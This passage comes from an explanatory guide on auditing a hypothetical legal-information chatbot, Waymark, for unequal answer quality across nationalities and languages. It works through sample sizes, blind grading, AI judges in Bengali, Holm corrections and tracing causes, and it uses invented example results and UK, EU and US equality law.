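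Each scenario has one version for each group being compared, and the list from the first step shows whether the answer should change between versions. When different rules apply to two groups, the auditors keep the practical problem the same in both versions.

A lawyer writes the correct answer and a checklist for every version before anyone sees Waymark's replies, and a second lawyer checks the answer and checklist against the source. The auditors then ask all the questions within a few days, in random order, starting a new conversation for each one. If they tested one group in March and another in June, a software update in between could look like unequal treatment.

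### How many questions the audit needs

Suppose Waymark's answers are fully correct for 75% of one group's questions and 65% of another's. The auditors want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to two groups with separate questions, gives the number needed in each group:

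n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01 ≈ 326

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more questions. Telling 75% from 70% takes about 1,250 questions per group, compared with 86 for telling 75% from 55%.

Matched scenarios can reduce these numbers, because a scenario that is hard for one group is often hard for the other. If scores on matched versions have a correlation of 0.5, about 164 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point gap. The reduction is smaller when the groups' rules differ so much that a scenario's difficulty for one group is a poor predictor of its difficulty for the other.

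The 326 questions must be independent, so the auditors can't write 33 scenarios and reword each one ten times. If Waymark doesn't know a rule, it will probably get most of the rewordings wrong, and the tenth wrong answer adds little information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

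Here m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ measures how alike their scores are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2. The 330 questions then carry as much information as about 40 independent ones, enough to detect only gaps of nearly 30 points or more. The correction is also unreliable with fewer than about 50 scenarios.

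Miller reports a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct margin of error was three times the one that ignored this grouping. Ignoring the grouping was like claiming to have nine times as many questions.

Rewordings still help to show whether a small change in phrasing alters the answer. Repeating a question is also useful, provided the auditors average its scores before comparing groups. In Miller's worked example, getting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, which would also halve the number of questions needed. No number of repeats could cut the variance in that example by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions would still add variance.

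Graded rubric scores may need fewer questions than a simple count of fully correct answers. A score that can only be 0 or 1 varies as much as any score with the same average can, whereas partial credit usually brings scores closer together. If rubric scores average 75% and 65%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the calculation becomes:

n = 7.85 × (0.2² + 0.2²) / 0.1² ≈ 63

With a standard deviation of 30 points, the number rises to 142. The saving also depends on the gap in rubric scores being as large as the gap in fully correct answers, and it may be smaller. The best model in Vals AI's immigration test, for instance, scored far higher on checklist items than on fully correct answers. An answer that leaves out only a filing deadline might score 90%, so the auditors should report both the rubric scores and the share of fully correct answers.

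If that test's 262 questions are evenly divided among its seven types of user, each type has about 37, enough to detect a gap of roughly 30 percentage points in the share of fully correct answers. Auditors may not find even 37 distinct scenarios for a narrow rule, in which case they have to combine related topics or accept that they can detect only large failures.

### 3. Grade without knowing the group

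Lawyers who know which group's answers they are grading may expect those answers to be worse, or try to compensate. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test of four AI products on 200 US legal research questions, shows how to limit this problem. Law firms and academics graded the answers blind, using a detailed rubric, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

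The AI products were more accurate than the study's control group of lawyers, so Waymark's graders should check each answer against the legal source instead of relying on memory. The auditors could also have lawyers answer a sample of the questions, which would show whether one group's questions are harder for people too.

Grading can't always be fully blind. A grader can't assess an answer about an Indian passport without learning the traveller's nationality, but the auditors can still hide the name of the system, the other group's answer and the difference they expect to find. Where nationality has no legal effect, they can also remove it from the text. A separate grader can judge tone after the auditors have replaced the names of countries and groups with neutral labels.

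Some answers need two graders, to show how much the scores depend on the person. In the three-city study by Curran and colleagues, the two lawyers worked from a written guide with examples, and both graded the same 24% of the responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

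If chance alone would make two graders agree 40% of the time, a kappa of 0.66 means that they agreed on about 80% of answers. Waymark's auditors should calculate kappa for each group. Low agreement on one group's answers may mean that its rules are unclear or its checklists are poor.

### AI judges in languages they know poorly

Four comparisons with 326 questions for each of two groups produce 2,608 answers, which would take about 435 hours to grade at ten minutes each. If the auditors asked every question four times, they would have 10,432 answers and over 1,700 hours of grading. Collecting the answers would cost much less than grading them. The models Vals AI tested cost between about one cent and $2.16 per question, so 10,432 answers would cost at most about $22,500.

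Auditors may therefore want to use a language model to do the grading, especially in Bengali, where they may struggle to find enough lawyers who read the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews how researchers use language models as judges. It found 650 papers on AI judges in a large archive of language research, but only 33 of them used one to evaluate text in a multilingual setting or a language with little training data.

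Of these 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human graders or known correct answers in at least one language. Some of them did so only in English, where the judge is likely to be most reliable. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those eight used the judge on text in languages with little training data. Fifteen of the 33 relied on a single family of models.

The errors can also favour one language. The review cites Hada and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when human graders disagreed, particularly in languages with less training data or a non-Latin script. Watts and colleagues found that AI judges agreed less with people when scoring answers in Bengali and Odia. These results mostly concern older models. Newer ones may do better, but the auditors would have to test that for the language and area of law they are grading.

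A generous judge can hide a real gap. Suppose the AI judge gives Waymark's English answers an average of 80% and its Bengali answers 75%. Lawyers who read the relevant language grade 100 random answers from each set. They agree with the judge on average in English but score the Bengali answers 10 points lower. The auditors can correct each group's average:

corrected score = judge's average for all answers + average of (lawyer's score − judge's score) in the sample

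The corrected scores are 80% in English and 65% in Bengali, so the gap is 15 points rather than 5. If the difference between the lawyer's and the judge's scores has a standard deviation of 20 points, a sample of 100 gives the correction a margin of error of about 4 points. The auditors could instead translate the Bengali answers into English for the judge, but the translations might be clearer than the answers residents received.

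### 4. Compare the groups

The table shows invented results for Waymark, graded by lawyers. Each row covers 326 different scenarios for each group. A favourable answer tells the person they can do what they asked about, such as travel without a visa, claim a benefit or challenge a decision.

| Topic and groups | Correct answer is favourable | Waymark's answer is favourable | Fully correct | Contains an irrelevant fraud warning | Pattern |
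|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European travel: Brazilian / Indian nationals | 82% / 5% | 81% / 6% | 75% / 74% | 2% / 2% | Lawful difference, equal quality |
| Universal credit: settled status / no recourse to public funds | 70% / 2% | 71% / 69% | 74% / 22% | 2% / 3% | Equal answers, hidden error |
| Challenging a benefit decision: English / Bengali | 60% / 60% | 61% / 60% | 75% / 65% | 2% / 2% | Quality gap |
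| Challenging a benefit decision: British / Nigerian nationals | 60% / 60% | 60% / 59% | 76% / 75% | 2% / 19% | Gap in tone only |

An auditor who compared only the rates of favourable answers would have flagged the travel questions, where Waymark treats the groups equally well, and missed three problems. The rates are similar on universal credit because Waymark wrongly tells people with the no-recourse condition that they can claim. When answering in Bengali, Waymark usually gives the right basic answer but leaves out details such as the deadline. Nigerian users get legal information as accurate as British users do, but with warnings about fraud that British users rarely see.

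The 95% confidence interval for the gap in fully correct answers between English and Bengali questions is 3 to 17 points, even if the auditors ignore the matching between the questions. The interval for the 1-point gap between Brazilian and Indian nationals is about −6 to 8 points. That result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the two nationalities get equally good answers.

With three measures for each of four comparisons, the auditors run 12 tests. If the tests were independent and Waymark had no faults, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method reduces this risk by ranking the p-values. The smallest must be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. The quality gap in Bengali has a p-value of about 0.005. It ranks fourth, behind three much larger differences, so its threshold is 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, and it narrowly passes.

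The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the auditors made, including any they don't report. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free program for such calculations, to apply Holm's method to published scores for nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After he corrected for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were no longer significant. He had only the total scores, and an analysis of individual answers might have confirmed more of the gaps.

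### 5. Trace each gap to its cause

The auditors first recheck the correct answers and a sample of the grades, because the mistake may be theirs. They then run further tests to separate four possible causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Compare each answer with its own dated correct answer | The answers differ but are equally good |
| Rule coverage | Ask for the rule directly, then supply the official text | Waymark states the rule wrongly, and the text corrects the answers |
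| Language | Ask about the same law in professionally translated questions | The gap remains although the law and the facts are identical |
| Treatment of the user | Change a name or nationality that has no legal effect | The answers change although the rule and the language do not |

The auditors ask Waymark whether people with the no-recourse condition can generally claim universal credit. If it answers yes, it has the rule wrong. If it correctly answers no, its error is in applying the rule when a resident mentions the condition among other facts. In that case, the company could have Waymark check a user's permission to stay before discussing income.

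Waymark could be doing worse in Bengali because it has a weak grasp of the language or because it fails to find the relevant guidance. The auditors repeat the questions with the official guidance included. If fully correct answers rise to 88% in English and 86% in Bengali, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, which suggests that finding the guidance was the main problem. The company could fix this by making Waymark search the English guidance as well when someone asks in Bengali.

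A change in a gap is harder to measure than the gap itself, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four averages rather than two. Reliably detecting a 10-point change takes about twice as many independent questions in each group as detecting a 10-point gap. Auditors should treat small changes as tentative evidence and check that the repair works on scenarios they haven't used before.

To test the fraud warnings, the auditors change "Nigerian" to "Canadian" and keep everything else the same. If the warnings almost disappear, they were triggered by Nigerian nationality specifically, not by foreign nationality in general. The auditors should also read Waymark's background instructions, since the company may have included one to warn users from certain countries. If it did, deleting that instruction could solve the problem.

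### 6. Repeat the audit when the law changes

An audit describes a system as it was on the dates of the test. In August 2026, NILC, which campaigns for immigrants' rights in the United States, reported in *Federal Court Strikes Down Trump's Discriminatory 75-Country Visa Ban* (2026) that a federal court in New York had struck down a ban on processing immigrant visas for people from 75 countries. An auditor who had written correct answers while the ban was in force would then have had to update them.

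Waymark's auditors link every scenario to its legal source. When a source changes, they update the correct answers and repeat the affected scenarios for every group. They also repeat a random sample of the other scenarios, because an update that fixes the system's answers about one rule can introduce errors about another. Any change to the underlying model, its instructions or its search tool is a reason to repeat the sample, even if the law hasn't changed.

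The auditors can also record how many days Waymark takes to give the new answer after a rule changes. If it reflects changes to pension rules within two days but takes three weeks for visa rules, migrants rely on outdated advice for longer than pensioners do. If the auditors keep some scenarios private, the company can't tune Waymark to them.

### The provider's legal duties

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids businesses and public bodies from discriminating when they provide services to the public. The ban includes indirect discrimination, where a practice that applies to everyone puts people who share a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage and the provider cannot show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

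Language is not a protected attribute under the Act, but most Bengali speakers share an ethnic or national origin, which the Act protects as part of race. A lasting quality gap in Bengali could therefore be indirect discrimination. The company might argue that closing the gap would cost too much, and it is uncertain how a court would weigh that argument. The fraud warnings carry a more obvious risk, because Waymark treats Nigerians differently on the basis of nationality itself.

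Under the public sector equality duty, the council must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups when it carries out its functions. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to keep details secret did not excuse the force. By the same reasoning, the council can't rely on the company's assurance alone that Waymark is fair. The duty concerns how public bodies make decisions, so it does not guarantee residents equally good answers.

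If the company sold Waymark to a city in the European Union, the EU AI Act would apply. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and requires providers of chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains where the high-risk category begins:

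- **High-risk:** a system that evaluates for a public authority whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, even if an official makes the final decision, and a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits.
- **Outside the relevant high-risk categories:** an assistant that answers visa or asylum applicants' common questions and guides them to the right form, and a chatbot on a court's website that explains deadlines and remedies.

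Waymark would probably fall outside the high-risk category if it only explained general rules. If it collected a resident's income and immigration status and told them whether they qualified, it would come closer to evaluating eligibility for the city. The draft's examples do not make clear whether that use would be high-risk, and the Commission may change them.

The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so the Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems would not cover an information chatbot that wrongly told residents they couldn't claim.

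Those requirements are also not yet in force for the uses described here. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes some audits easier. Previously, the Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, where using the data is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The company could therefore study how Waymark had treated real users of different ethnic origins. It should first consider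 swap tests with invented people, which can answer many of the same questions without anyone's personal data.

US federal policy has moved away from requiring services in languages other than English. An executive order from 2000 required federal agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. President Trump revoked it in March 2025, when he made English the official language. Agencies could still keep their existing services, but in July 2025 the Justice Department urged them to reduce non-essential multilingual services and pointed to AI translation as a cheaper way to communicate.

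Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still forbids federally funded organisations to discriminate by national origin. But in December 2025, the Justice Department removed the rules against practices with unintended discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations. A Bengali speaker who received worse answers from a federally funded chatbot would therefore find them harder to challenge under US federal law than under British law, unless they could show that the difference was intentional. Some states and cities have their own language-access laws, so the auditors would need to check the rules wherever the chatbot operates.
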